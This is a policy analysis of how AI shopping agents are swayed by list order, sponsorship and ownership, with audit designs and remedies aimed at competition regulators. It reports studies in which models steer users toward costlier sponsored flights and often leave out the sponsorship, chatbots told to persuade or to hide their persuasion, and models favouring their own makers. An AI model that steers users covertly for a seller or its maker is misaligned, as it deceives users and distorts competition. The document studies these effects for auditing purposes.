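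*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which of two qualities a future update should improve, a question with no right answer. Swapping the order reversed the choice in 18.8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Terra and 46.2% for Claude Sonnet 5, so newer models are clearly affected too. Order seems to matter most when the options are close or the user has said little about what they want, and both are common in shopping. In the Chicago search, nine rooms met the user's conditions, and the request gave no way to rank them.

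### When the agent has to go and look

In the studies so far, the models received all their information at once. A real agent often has to search, open pages and wait for replies, so it can stop early, as people do.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built, in which AI agents act for both buyers and sellers. The buyers' agents search for a restaurant or a contractor, send messages, receive offers and pay. When the search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each business about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the third result 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

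GPT-4.1 strongly favored the top left corner in Allouah and colleagues' shop, where it bought from a single page. In Microsoft's market, it first had to decide which businesses to contact. A model's behavior on one task may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves on another.

The order in which offers arrived mattered far more in Microsoft's market. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some versions of the test. They seemed to settle for the first acceptable offer without comparing it with others. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more from answering quickly than from cutting its prices.

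When the researchers gave agents 100 search results instead of three, buyers' gains (the value of getting what they needed minus the price they paid) fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, ran a similar test on ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using questions about invented facts instead of products. The first page of search results always contained a document supporting the right answer and another supporting a wrong one, and only their order changed. The agent saw short extracts and had three steps to search and open documents.

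Putting the misleading document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points, depending on the model. The increase was 26 points for Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers supplied all the documents in full at the start, they detected no effect in nine of the ten models.

Opus 5 made its mistakes in much the same way as the Expedia shoppers. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened the document with the right answer in 58 trials and gave no wrong answers in those trials. In the 142 trials where it didn't open that document, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, opened the document with the right answer in 193 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them.

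Agents that have to search can stop early, as people do, and some are swayed by the order of options even after reading the evidence. An agent that browses hotel sites faces both problems. One that receives a complete product feed avoids the first, but Allouah and colleagues' results suggest that it can still favor certain positions in the list when several products would be suitable.

### Why telling the model to ignore order does little

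Allouah and colleagues tested whether AI agents would disregard order if told to, by adding the sentence "Do not be influenced by the position of the product." to the agents' instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, the position effect didn't change by more than chance could explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row fell by about a third, but its preference for the third column grew.

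When the researchers also told the models to prioritize price, the weight on price more than tripled for every model. The position effect shrank but didn't disappear.

The difference probably arises because a model can weigh price more or less heavily when told to, but doesn't deliberately use an option's place on the list, so an instruction to ignore place changes little. Baig and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they asked each model to give a reason for its choice, at most 0.7% of the reasons mentioned place on the list, although it accounted for about 4% of what moved the recommendations. The effect more likely comes from how a model processes a sequence of text, though none of these experiments looked inside the models to find the cause.

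Only tests with shuffled lists can show whether the order of options affects an agent's choices. The agent's own explanation won't reveal the effect, and a line in its instructions doesn't show that its maker has removed it. Shuffling the options before the model reads them is a possible correction, separate from testing.

### What this means for rules written for screens

The DMA's rules on defaults and ranking are based on how people behave. Fletcher and Vasas list the relevant tendencies, including choosing the highest-ranked option and noticing whatever is most prominent. They add that these habits can be sensible for people with limited time and attention. A regulator who sees one service in a large box at the top of a screen can predict fairly well what people will do.

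That kind of inspection doesn't work for a list that only an AI model reads. The best position may be first, second or third, depending on the model, and it can change with an update. A store could also send agents a different order from the one it shows people, and an inspector who checked only the website would miss the difference. The DMA defines ranking partly by prominence. To judge prominence in a product feed, the Commission would have to test which positions the main agents favor and repeat the tests when the models change.

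If agents tend to accept the first offer they receive, a marketplace can gain an advantage by passing on its own offer slightly sooner, without changing the order of any list. It isn't clear that a ban on favorable ranking would cover this, though the timing of offers might affect sales more than their order in a list does.

Under delegation, the agent picks from the store's list, so only the store's order matters. Under assistance, the agent gives the person a second list, so the store's order influences the agent, and the agent's order then influences the person. A room that a booking site lists first may gain a little at each stage. A rule that covers only the site or only the agent would miss part of that effect.

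When the options are close, position bias harms sellers more than buyers. A user whose agent picks the first option loses little, perhaps a few dollars on a hotel stay. But people vary in how far they scroll, while a model that favors the top row does so for all its users. A hotel in the wrong position could therefore lose a large share of the bookings for which it is nearly tied with its rivals. This makes position effects in the better models more a matter of competition between sellers than of protecting buyers. With weak models that ignore price, buyers need protection too.

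Fletcher and Vasas distinguish habits people already have from designs that exploit those habits, and they expect the DMA to work better against the designs. An AI model's position effect starts out as an unintended habit, but a store or an agent's maker can use it to steer the model's choices once they know which position it favors and can decide what goes there.

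## Whether agents favour their owners and paying sellers

If Gemini kept ranking rooms on Google's own lodging service above equally good ones on Booking.com, the cause might not be obvious. Google may have built the agent to do that, or the hotels may have paid for a higher ranking. The model may also have learned from its training text to favour anything called Google, although nobody at the company wanted that.

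The user sees the same list whether an agent favours its owner's products, sellers who paid, or a well-known brand by accident, but the law treats these cases differently. The DMA's ban on self-preferencing covers only a gatekeeper's own products, and rules on hidden advertising apply only if someone paid. An unintended bias towards a famous hotel chain breaks neither.

No published test has shown that a shopping agent now on the market ranks its owner's products above comparable ones because of who owns them. The European Commission found this kind of favouring in July 2026, but in Google's search results rather than a shopping agent. Most research on AI models concerns what they could be made to do.

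### How to tell the causes apart

A competition authority would want to rerun a request with only the ownership of an offer changed, which can show that ownership affects the agent's results. To prove that Google designed the agent to favor its own service, an auditor needs Google's ranking rules or the agent's hidden instructions.

Comparing the consumer app with the bare model can also help show where a bias comes from. AI companies sell access to their models through an API, which lets other people's software use them directly. A bias that appears in the app but not through the API probably comes from something the company added.

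If payment affects ranking, a hotel should move up when its contract starts and down when it ends, while similar hotels without contracts stay where they were, but outsiders rarely know those dates. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that sponsorship labels are designed for visible ads, whereas payment could change which products an assistant names and how it describes them in its own words.

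A learned preference should appear even when nobody has paid or given instructions. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found stable preferences of this sort in three AI assistants. In at least half of the topics, all three put their preferred brand or other entity in their top five more than 80% of the time. For laptops, the ranking barely changed with the wording of the question or the type of user.

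### The French test of ChatGPT and Gemini

Between May 20 and 30, 2026, the Autorité de la concurrence asked ChatGPT and Gemini 350 purchase questions: 100 each on electronics, household appliances and transport, and 50 on hotels. It also asked 200 follow-up questions on electronics and appliances, requesting priced offers from French retailers. It queried both agents through their APIs with web search on, and recorded which websites each agent consulted and which ChatGPT cited.

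ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87.4% of the purchase questions but cited it for only 1.0%. It consulted Wikipedia for 32.0% and cited it for 3.5%. The Autorité warns that the test has no statistical significance and that nobody should treat its results as findings.

The percentages also seem to use different totals. Reddit's 306 consultations are 87.4% of 350 questions, but its two citations make 1.0% only if divided by 200. Out of 350, they would be 0.6%. For the follow-up questions, the published Reddit figure is 48.9%, which is 171 out of 350, although there were only 200 follow-ups. Out of 200, it would be 85.5%, so ChatGPT apparently relied on Reddit about as much when it looked for prices as it did for the 350 questions.

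The gap between consulting and citing exists under either total, but it doesn't show favouritism. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) measured the same gap in September. ChatGPT's search returned about 37 pages per question through the API and the answer cited about three, so most pages go uncited whoever owns them.

Reddit is also a poor example of bias for or against a source. It doesn't compete with the retailers to sell washing machines, and OpenAI has an agreement with it for real-time access to its data. If that agreement made Reddit more prominent, ChatGPT should cite it more often. It would be more suspicious if ChatGPT consulted two similar retailers equally often but cited the one with an OpenAI contract far more.

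Gemini's results are mixed on whether it favours Google. It consulted YouTube, which Google owns, for 19.4% of the purchase questions, more than any other site. ChatGPT consulted YouTube for 8.6%. But for the follow-ups, Gemini consulted Idealo, a price comparison site that competes with Google Shopping, 87% of the time.

The Autorité's test may also have exaggerated YouTube's role because it used the API. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent 117 real shopping questions to the consumer versions and the APIs at almost the same time. YouTube was 44 percentage points more likely to appear as a source through Gemini's API than in the consumer version. On the other hand, the Autorité notes that the consumer version of Gemini seems to build in more of Google's own apps, so its test may have missed other Google services.

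Any future test will need to repeat its questions many times, because a hotel that disappears from one answer may return in the next. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question twice, the two answers had on average only 18% of their products in common. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

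The clearest distortion in the French test looks accidental. ChatGPT often translated French questions into English before searching, so it found more English-language sources. A French review site could lose readers as a result, even though nobody had paid for this outcome and OpenAI had nothing to gain from it.

### What models do when told to promote a seller

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants and choose between two flights. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the models favor airlines that paid the company a commission. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other. The researchers picked the sponsored airlines at random, so a preference for famous airlines can't explain the results.

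Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, models recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. An auditor who tested with only one kind of user could badly misjudge how much a model steers people.

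In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that had no sponsorship. Every model sometimes mentioned the sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight, but when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and the price 21% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

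Instructions to put the customer first worked at least partly for many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often when given them, in many cases over 90% of the time.

The travel blog View from the Wing objects that the study shows only that models follow instructions, not that ChatGPT or Gemini steers anyone today. That is correct. The blog also objects that the researchers treated the cheapest flight as the best one for the user. This objection is weaker because random sponsorship evens out differences between airlines, though some travelers would gladly pay more for a better one. The study does show that a company could steer most of these models with only a mild suggestion in text that users never see.

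Users can easily avoid most sponsored recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten models with downloadable weights and two from OpenAI. With that request, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the ten models and from 53.0% to zero on OpenAI's two. This only helps people who think to ask, and when a user delegates the choice to an agent, there may be nobody reading the table.

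Maier and colleagues could still access only two of the original 23 models. A regulator that receives a complaint about an agent's recommendation may likewise find that the model behind it is no longer available.

### Whether shoppers notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book from a real catalog. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any promotion and which books the system had favored.

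| How the shop promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

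The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed nothing scored zero.

Random choice would give 20% in the middle column, so putting sponsored books first made little difference here. Persuasion nearly tripled the sponsored books' share. Only 22% of people who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, although those who did usually named the right book.

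The labels did little to protect people. They lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. That is a bad sign for rules that rely on disclosure, including the commission notice in the proposed Digital Fairness Act. But that notice would come with a request to confirm the purchase, which is harder to overlook than a label and which the experiment didn't test.

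The participants didn't seem to lose much. They could keep their book or swap it for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 points. The losses were small partly because the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others. A hotel that pays for promotion because its rooms are overpriced would harm users more. In the experiment, most of the harm would have fallen on authors who hadn't paid.

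Wording had far more effect than position, so the tone of ordinary answers matters too. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT stated a personal preference, such as "my pick," in 79% of the answers that recommended a product. Gemini did so in 7%, and the AI summaries in Google's search results in 2%. Nothing suggests that anyone paid for those picks, but a paid pick in ChatGPT's usual style would resemble the persuading chatbot's answers more than the neutral one's.

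### Models and their own makers

The closest evidence that models people use favour their owners comes from rankings of AI products. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with benchmark results. On average, the models put their own company's products 0.2 places higher than the benchmarks justified, a small effect equivalent to moving up one place in one list out of five. OpenAI's models did this most.

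A blog post, Pinkowish's *LLMs Play Favorites*, describes a larger effect in a more artificial test. Four AI companies submitted identical offers to a fictional firm, and a model had to choose one. The two OpenAI models strongly favoured OpenAI, even when their instructions didn't mention which company had made the models. A blog post is weaker evidence than a published study, but the offers were identical, so differences in quality can't explain the preference.

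Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) suggest a possible cause in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They asked models to put one of two AI names next to each word in lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all paired the pleasant words with their own names and the unpleasant ones with a rival's in 87% to 98% of cases. Through the API, GPT-4o's preference disappeared.

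The researchers suspected that the websites' hidden instructions caused the difference, since these typically begin by telling the model its name and who made it. When they added a line with this information through the API, the preference came back. GPT-4o favored Gemini when told that it was Gemini. The effect extended to the companies. GPT-4o preferred OpenAI to Google in 98% of cases when told it was ChatGPT, and in 10% when told it was Gemini.

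Effects on practical judgments were much smaller. GPT-4o, told that it was ChatGPT, rated a job candidate who praised ChatGPT at 5.17 and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. A difference of that size could decide between two nearly equal hotels, and telling an agent its identity in the same way might make it favour its maker's booking service. Neither Lehr and colleagues nor Dubash and Friedler tested how models judge hotels or shop goods.

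If the effect does carry over, it would be hard to attribute to one cause, because the company would have written the line for an ordinary reason and the bias would come from training. The company would still gain the sale. An audit through the API could easily miss the effect, because the line is often absent there.

### Amazon's own brands

Before AI agents, researchers studied the same problem in Amazon's search results, where Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, compete with other sellers' products. A simple comparison of rankings would be weak evidence of favouritism, because a cheap, popular battery deserves a high place whoever makes it.

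*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) compared the visibility of Amazon Basics products with that of similar store-brand products from other sellers. It found almost no self-preferencing in two studies, after accounting for attributes that can legitimately affect a recommendation. It covered only unpaid, non-personalized search results.

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay used a browser plugin to record the Amazon search results that individual shoppers saw. They found that Amazon's brands ranked higher than other products with similar observable features.

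The two results come from different data and comparisons, so they do not directly contradict each other. The answer can also depend on which attributes a study accepts as legitimate reasons for a high rank. Adjusting for past sales may hide favouring, because products gain some of those sales by ranking high in earlier searches. Leaving out something shoppers care about, such as fast delivery, can make a deserved high rank look like favouring.

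An agent is easier to test in one respect, because a researcher can give a model a list of batteries, swap the brand names and see whether its choice follows the name. Outsiders can't do this with an assistant such as Rufus, which draws on Amazon's own catalog, so they would still have to compare products that are only roughly alike.

### A simulated store that learns to exploit an agent

A store and its sellers could also profit from an agent's habits without paying its maker. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a store with six sellers whose products differ in quality and price. The store decides how much sellers' bids count in its ranking, which products get badges such as "Top Pick" and whether to show decoys, options meant to make another product look better. The sellers decide how much to bid and how aggressively to write their descriptions. The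 store and sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds without communicating.

No AI model takes part. The agent is a formula that scores each product:

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses

A place in the top three adds 0.90 to an option's score, first place adds another 0.40, and a badge adds 1.20. Decoys and manipulative descriptions can add more. As in Allouah and colleagues' model, agents pick options with higher scores more often.

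Affonso measures the shopper's gain as quality minus price. In a market where the store ranks by quality and sellers write honest descriptions, the average gain is 0.303. When only the store learns, it falls by 27%. When only the sellers learn, it rises by almost 10%, because the better sellers earn more per sale and can spend more on their descriptions. When both learn, it falls by 37%, to 0.191. The separate effects add up to a fall of only 17%, so about 20 percentage points of the fall come from both learning together.

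Affonso calls this tacit collusion, and argues that competition law would struggle with it because there is no agreement to find. The store's ranking matters most. Sellers' learning helped shoppers as long as the store gave quality some weight, but reduced shoppers' gain by 69% when the store ranked by bids alone.

The size of the harm depends heavily on the assumed bonuses. When the agent had none of these biases, the extra harm from the combination fell from 19.7 points to 0.7. Affonso takes this to confirm that the biases cause the problem, which is fair within the model. He took the bonus values from earlier research, including Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, and calls them conservative.

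The position weights look far from conservative next to the weight on price. A place in the top three adds 0.90 and each unit of price subtracts 0.30, so the place makes up for a price increase of 3.0. The most expensive product in the market costs 0.49, so the simulated agent would accept an increase of more than 600% on any product in exchange for a top-three place. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, the top row made up for an increase of at most 113%.

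The agent also gives quality very little weight. Without the bonuses, the scores of the best and worst products differ by only about 0.05. By the formula, the agent would then pick the best product 17% of the time and the worst 16%, which is almost random. The average shopper would gain about 0.14, less than the 0.191 they still gain from the biased agent after the store and sellers have exploited it. In this market the bonuses make up for the agent's weak response to quality, and they help shoppers whenever the store ranks honestly.

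Affonso also tested other values. With three times the weight on quality, the combination still added 10.6 points of harm, so it may also increase harm with better agents. He used a formula instead of real models because running them for thousands of rounds would take too much computing power. A check that needs less computing power would be to let the store and sellers learn against the formula, then have current models shop in the resulting market.

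## Whether neutral ordering can be defined and checked

A regulator who wants to ban favoritism has to say how the agent should rank options instead. Requiring "neutral" ordering isn't specific enough, because people use the word in at least three ways, which can lead to different rankings of the same hotels.

### Three meanings of neutral

Some people call an ordering neutral if the agent applies the same ranking rule to every seller, which is roughly what Article 6(5) of the DMA requires of gatekeepers. Others call it neutral if the agent puts the best option for the particular user first. A third meaning is that equally good options are equally likely to come first.

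Each definition of neutral ordering is harder to apply when an agent returns a single answer. Judging all options by equal criteria can be fair even when people see only the winner, but it gives every booking to one room even if that room ranks only slightly above the others. Giving rooms equal chances would spread those bookings out, but nobody could tell from one answer whether the agent had done so. Choosing the best option for the user seems the natural standard here, but the agent may not know which option that is. For example, someone who asks for two nights in Chicago for $400 hasn't said whether a better location is worth another $30.

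Suppose the agent's maker owns the best room. A rule that pushed it down the list would hurt the user. Equal criteria let it come first, provided the maker would have chosen the same criteria if someone else owned the room, which is hard to establish. In 2022, Bruegel described a hypothetical case in which Amazon ranks products by price, which shoppers care about, because it knows its size lets it charge less than anyone else. Bruegel also described a real search for the film *Top Gun: Maverick*, in which Google listed its own film store ahead of Apple's because Google's price was lower. A comparison site showed several providers charging the same price for that film. Equal chances would matter among those providers, but not for a room that is plainly better than the rest.

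A store's own assistant can find the best battery in stock and make clear that it looked no further, but another store may sell a better one for the user. Equal criteria and equal chances make sense in a marketplace like Amazon's, where the store's brands compete with other sellers' goods, but they don't apply in a shop that sells only its own products.

A more workable definition specifies only which factors must not affect the agent's choice. An agent is neutral between sellers if changing who owns an offer, or what its seller pays, doesn't change the offer's chance of being picked. This can be checked without knowing which option is best. An agent can still pick its owner's product when that product is better, and a store's assistant can be neutral among the goods it stocks.

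An agent that picked rooms at random would also pass, so its competence needs a separate test. Allouah and colleagues used sets of products with exactly one right answer, such as listings that were identical except that one was cheaper. GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest listing about 9% of the time when the price gap was small, and missed the highest-rated listing about 15% of the time when its rating was only 0.1 stars higher. Tests like these can expose an error-prone agent, but real hotels rarely differ in only one respect.

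### What a commission does to the choice

Suppose an agent scores each hotel room by its value to the user plus w times the commission the hotel pays. A room's value is what it is worth to the user in dollars, minus its price. Room A has a value of 80 and a commission of 2, and Room B has a value of 77 and a commission of 10.

Score of A = 80 + 2w

Score of B = 77 + 10w

B wins when 8w > 3, or w > 0.375. The user then gets a room worth $77 instead of $80, while the agent's maker earns $8 more. At that threshold, the maker values a dollar of its own commission the same as about 38 cents of the user's money.

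Requiring equal criteria doesn't rule this out, because the same formula applies to every hotel. With w at 0.4, A could regain first place by raising its commission from $2 to just over $2.50. But the formula fails the standard of the best option for the user, and it fails the negative definition, since B ranks first only because of the commission it pays.

A smaller weight is harder to spot. If w is 0.1, A wins this contest and the user loses nothing, but B would still beat any room with A's commission whose value was less than 80 cents higher than B's. In general, the room with the higher commission wins whenever the gap in value is smaller than w times the gap in commission, and the user's loss on any one booking can't exceed that product. A low weight therefore costs each user very little, but it can put the higher-paying hotel first in nearly every close contest. If the maker owns room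 B, the same arithmetic applies with its profit on the room in place of the commission.

### An accurate shortlist that leaves someone worse off

Removing the commission doesn't guarantee a good result. In Guo and colleagues' model, the assistant earns nothing from its ranking and always shows each person the best two products, yet some people end up worse off than they were without the assistant.

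In the model, people give too little weight to price or quality, whichever differs proportionally less between the two products.

| Room | Worth to the user | Price without AI | Price with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakeside | $600 | $300 | $290 |
| Central | $500 | $220 | $220 |
| Airport | $200 | $90 | $90 |

Without AI, the user sees only the Lakeside and the Airport on a booking site. The Lakeside costs 3.3 times as much as the Airport and is worth 3 times as much, so price stands out. Suppose the user then counts only 60% of what each room is worth. The Lakeside seems to offer a gain of $360 − $300 = $60, and the Airport $120 − $90 = $30. The user books the Lakeside and gains $300, since the room's full worth is $600.

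The assistant can also reach the Central, and the extra competition makes the Lakeside cut its price by $10. The true gains are now $310 for the Lakeside, $280 for the Central and $110 for the Airport, so the assistant correctly lists the Lakeside first and the Central second. Price again stands out to the user, so the Lakeside seems to offer 360 − 290 = $70 and the Central 300 − 220 = $80, and the user books the Central. The user ends up $20 worse off than with the original booking, even though the original room is now cheaper and listed first.

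The assistant could have prevented this by showing the Airport beside the Lakeside, because the user would then have booked the Lakeside. But it would have hidden the second-best room to influence the choice, and the Central's owner could fairly call that steering. So what is best for the user can conflict with equal criteria even when nobody pays anything.

An agent that books directly avoids the problem, at least at given prices, because it would book the Lakeside. But prices may change, since such an agent gives quality its full weight, which can let the better hotels charge more. In the model, delegation leaves nobody worse off than without AI if both products the platform hosts get cheaper, but consumers as a whole lose if both get more expensive.

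This is theory, and nobody has measured how often real assistants cause such switches. Guo and colleagues sensibly conclude that regulators should evaluate the purchases people end up making as well as the accuracy of the ranking.

### Separating ownership from position

It is easier to test an agent for favoritism than to test whether its choices are good for the user. Suppose an auditor gives an agent the same request many times and changes only who owns room B and whether B comes first or second in the list the agent reads. These invented results show how often the agent picks B.

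| | B listed first | B listed second |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's maker owns B | 80% | 50% |
| Another company owns B | 60% | 30% |

Ownership adds 20 percentage points in either position, and first place adds 30 points whoever owns the room. An auditor who saw only the maker's room in first place and a competitor's in second would compare 80% with 30% and wrongly attribute all 50 points to ownership. In real results, the effect of ownership may depend on position. If the top left figure were 95%, ownership would add 35 points in first place and 20 in second, and the auditor should report both.

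Song, Park and colleagues (2026) came close to this design with real search results in *Source Preference in the Wild*. They had 12 models search for products, hotels and academic papers, then paired items from different websites that met the same requirements. They ran each pair four times to cover every combination of website labels and order, leaving the titles and descriptions unchanged. Models chose the same hotel listing 2.5 to 24.1 percentage points more often when it carried the label of a site they tended to favor, though for three of the models the difference could be due to chance. For shopping, the gain was 19 to 65 points.

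These preferences were about sites such as Booking.com and Walmart, not the models' owners, but an auditor could swap ownership in the same way. Deleting the owner's name would be a weaker test. When Song and colleagues hid web addresses and site names, the models' preferences shrank but didn't disappear, possibly because the remaining text still differed.

The share of picks can also hide how strong a preference is, as Buecheler and colleagues showed by raising prices. An auditor could do the same, raising the price of the maker's room until the agent picked it half the time. That premium would measure in money what ownership is worth to the hotel, and a court may find this easier to weigh than a percentage of picks.

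### What an auditor needs

A single run is weak evidence of how an agent ranks options. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* cites earlier work in which the same prompt, rerun 30 times in a day, gave recommendation lists that overlapped by only 50% to 61%. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, advises auditors to repeat every query and include the variation in their reported uncertainty. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that the research literature gives no guidance on how many runs are enough.

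By a rough statistical estimate, about 90 runs in each of the invented audit's four cells would usually be enough to detect a 20-point ownership effect at either position. Detecting a 2-point effect would take nearly 10,000 runs with each owner. An auditor would have to repeat this for different cities, budgets and kinds of traveler, so even a well-run audit could easily miss a small bias in a close market.

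The auditor also needs to control which options the agent ranks. Allouah and colleagues could do this because they built the shop themselves. A live agent finds its own offers, and a test of ordering can't cover a hotel that the agent never finds. The auditor therefore needs a log of the offers that the agent found and dropped, and ideally a test mode in which the auditor supplies the list.

Access to the model alone isn't enough to check how an agent orders options. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave to identical questions through their websites and through the API. The API answers were 3.4 points more accurate on average, and changing the API's instructions and settings didn't reliably close the gap. The gap may be wider for shopping. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues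 found that ChatGPT's website and its API shared on average only 12% of their cited websites for the same product question.

The Commission can demand data, algorithms and internal test results from gatekeepers, and it can appoint outside auditors. Bruegel recommends rotating the auditors so that they don't grow too close to the company. Most makers of standalone agents aren't gatekeepers, so the Commission couldn't use these powers on them.

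#### Personalization

When rankings are personalized, a company can always say that the user's history explains the order. An auditor can test this claim by using test accounts with identical histories and varying only who owns room B. The histories would have to look real, and the auditor would need several kinds, because models in the flight-booking tests recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off.

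Wang and colleagues used fresh browser sessions with memory turned off, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used logged-out sessions. These controls made their comparisons cleaner but removed what a regular user of a shopping agent would experience. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health advice from chatbots, points out that companies don't document all of these settings, so researchers can't fully recreate them through the API.

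A customer's history can also preserve earlier steering. If an agent kept sending someone to its maker's hotels, its memory would suggest that the person likes those hotels. Test accounts with identical histories wouldn't reveal this, because they would all contain the same bias. The auditor would have to start with new accounts and follow them for months.

#### Updates

Wang and colleagues submitted each question to the website and the API within seconds of each other, so an update was unlikely to fall between the two. Later updates can still make the result of such a comparison outdated. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row when Google replaced the preview version with the official release.

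An audit therefore covers only one version of an agent on one date. Companies could keep old versions available to regulators and record which version served each user. A regulator could also rerun a standard set of requests after every update, but it would have to keep some of them secret so that companies couldn't tune their agents to pass.

### Remedies

#### Averaging over orders

The simplest remedy for position effects is to run the model several times with the options in different positions and average the results. With ten rooms, the agent's maker can run it ten times, moving the first room to the end of the list each time, so that every room appears in every position once. Trying every possible order would take 3,628,800 runs. *BayesBench* (2026) proves that rotating the list cancels position bias exactly if each position adds a fixed amount to the chance that the model picks the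 option there.

In the invented audit, B averages 65% across the two orders when the maker owns it and 45% when another company does. Averaging removes the position effect but leaves the 20-point ownership effect, so a company could truthfully advertise that it rotates its lists while still favoring its own rooms.

Rotation also misses some effects of order. Suppose a model favors room A whenever the rooms run in the circular order A, B, C. The rotations ABC, BCA and CAB all keep that circular order, so averaging over them leaves the bias in place. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) recommends sets of orders that include the reverse of each order. For four rooms, one such set is ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each room still appears in each position once, and the set takes no more runs than rotation.

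On exam questions with six possible answers, these sets reduced the error caused by order by 61% and 40%, compared with rotation, on the two newest models tested. They raised the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point. An odd number of options requires two runs per option, so the nine Chicago rooms would take 18.

Yuan and Yuan also show that an audit based on rotations can't detect the order effects that remain after averaging over the same rotations. An auditor should therefore test orders that the company doesn't use.

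Ten runs take roughly ten times as much computing as one, although *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) reduces this by processing the different orders together. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) needs only one run. It changes how a model reads a list so that the model scores each item against the user's history without seeing the other items. Rankings of films and books then barely depended on the order of the list, with a small loss of quality. But the model can no longer compare items, which may matter more for hotels, where a price looks high or low only beside other prices.

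None of this helps an agent that opens hotel sites one by one and stops at the first good offer. It would have to collect the offers before choosing.

#### Random tie-breaking

The agent could put equal chances into practice by drawing lots among rooms that are about equally good. Someone has to decide how close two rooms must be to count as tied. If the margin is $3, rooms A and B are tied, and the user loses $1.50 on average. If the margin is zero, rooms almost never tie, so the draw is rarely used.

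Sellers could game a random draw between tied rooms. A chain with five similar hotels would get five entries and an independent hotel would get one, unless the rule gave each owner a single entry. Random draws still make audits easier, because the company can log each draw and an auditor can check whether tied rooms won about equally often. They work best as a last step, after the agent has ranked the rooms on their merits.

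#### A second offer

If Amazon's duty to show a second offer applied to an agent that earns commissions, the agent would have to show room A beside room B. The user could then see that A is better without understanding the commission.

The Lakeside example is a reason not to require a second offer everywhere, because the second offer there led the user away from the best room. It makes more sense to require one only when the agent's maker has a financial stake in the first offer, since the risk of steering is then greater than the risk of a distracting comparison. When the user has delegated the choice to the agent, a second offer has no effect if nobody looks at it.

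#### Criteria that the user sets

A user could ask for the lowest total price among hotels within a mile of the conference center that are rated at least 8 out of 10. An outsider with the same offers could then recompute which one is best for the user. Recent models also follow such instructions well. Allouah and colleagues found that the newest ones made almost no errors when the request set a budget, a color or a brand.

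Many things people want from a hotel can't be expressed as numbers, so the agent may have to ask about them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) treats the choice of questions as a possible form of commercial influence, though its test used simulated shoppers. An agent that asks about breakfast but never about noise favors hotels with good breakfasts on busy streets, and an auditor who checked only the final ranking would miss this.

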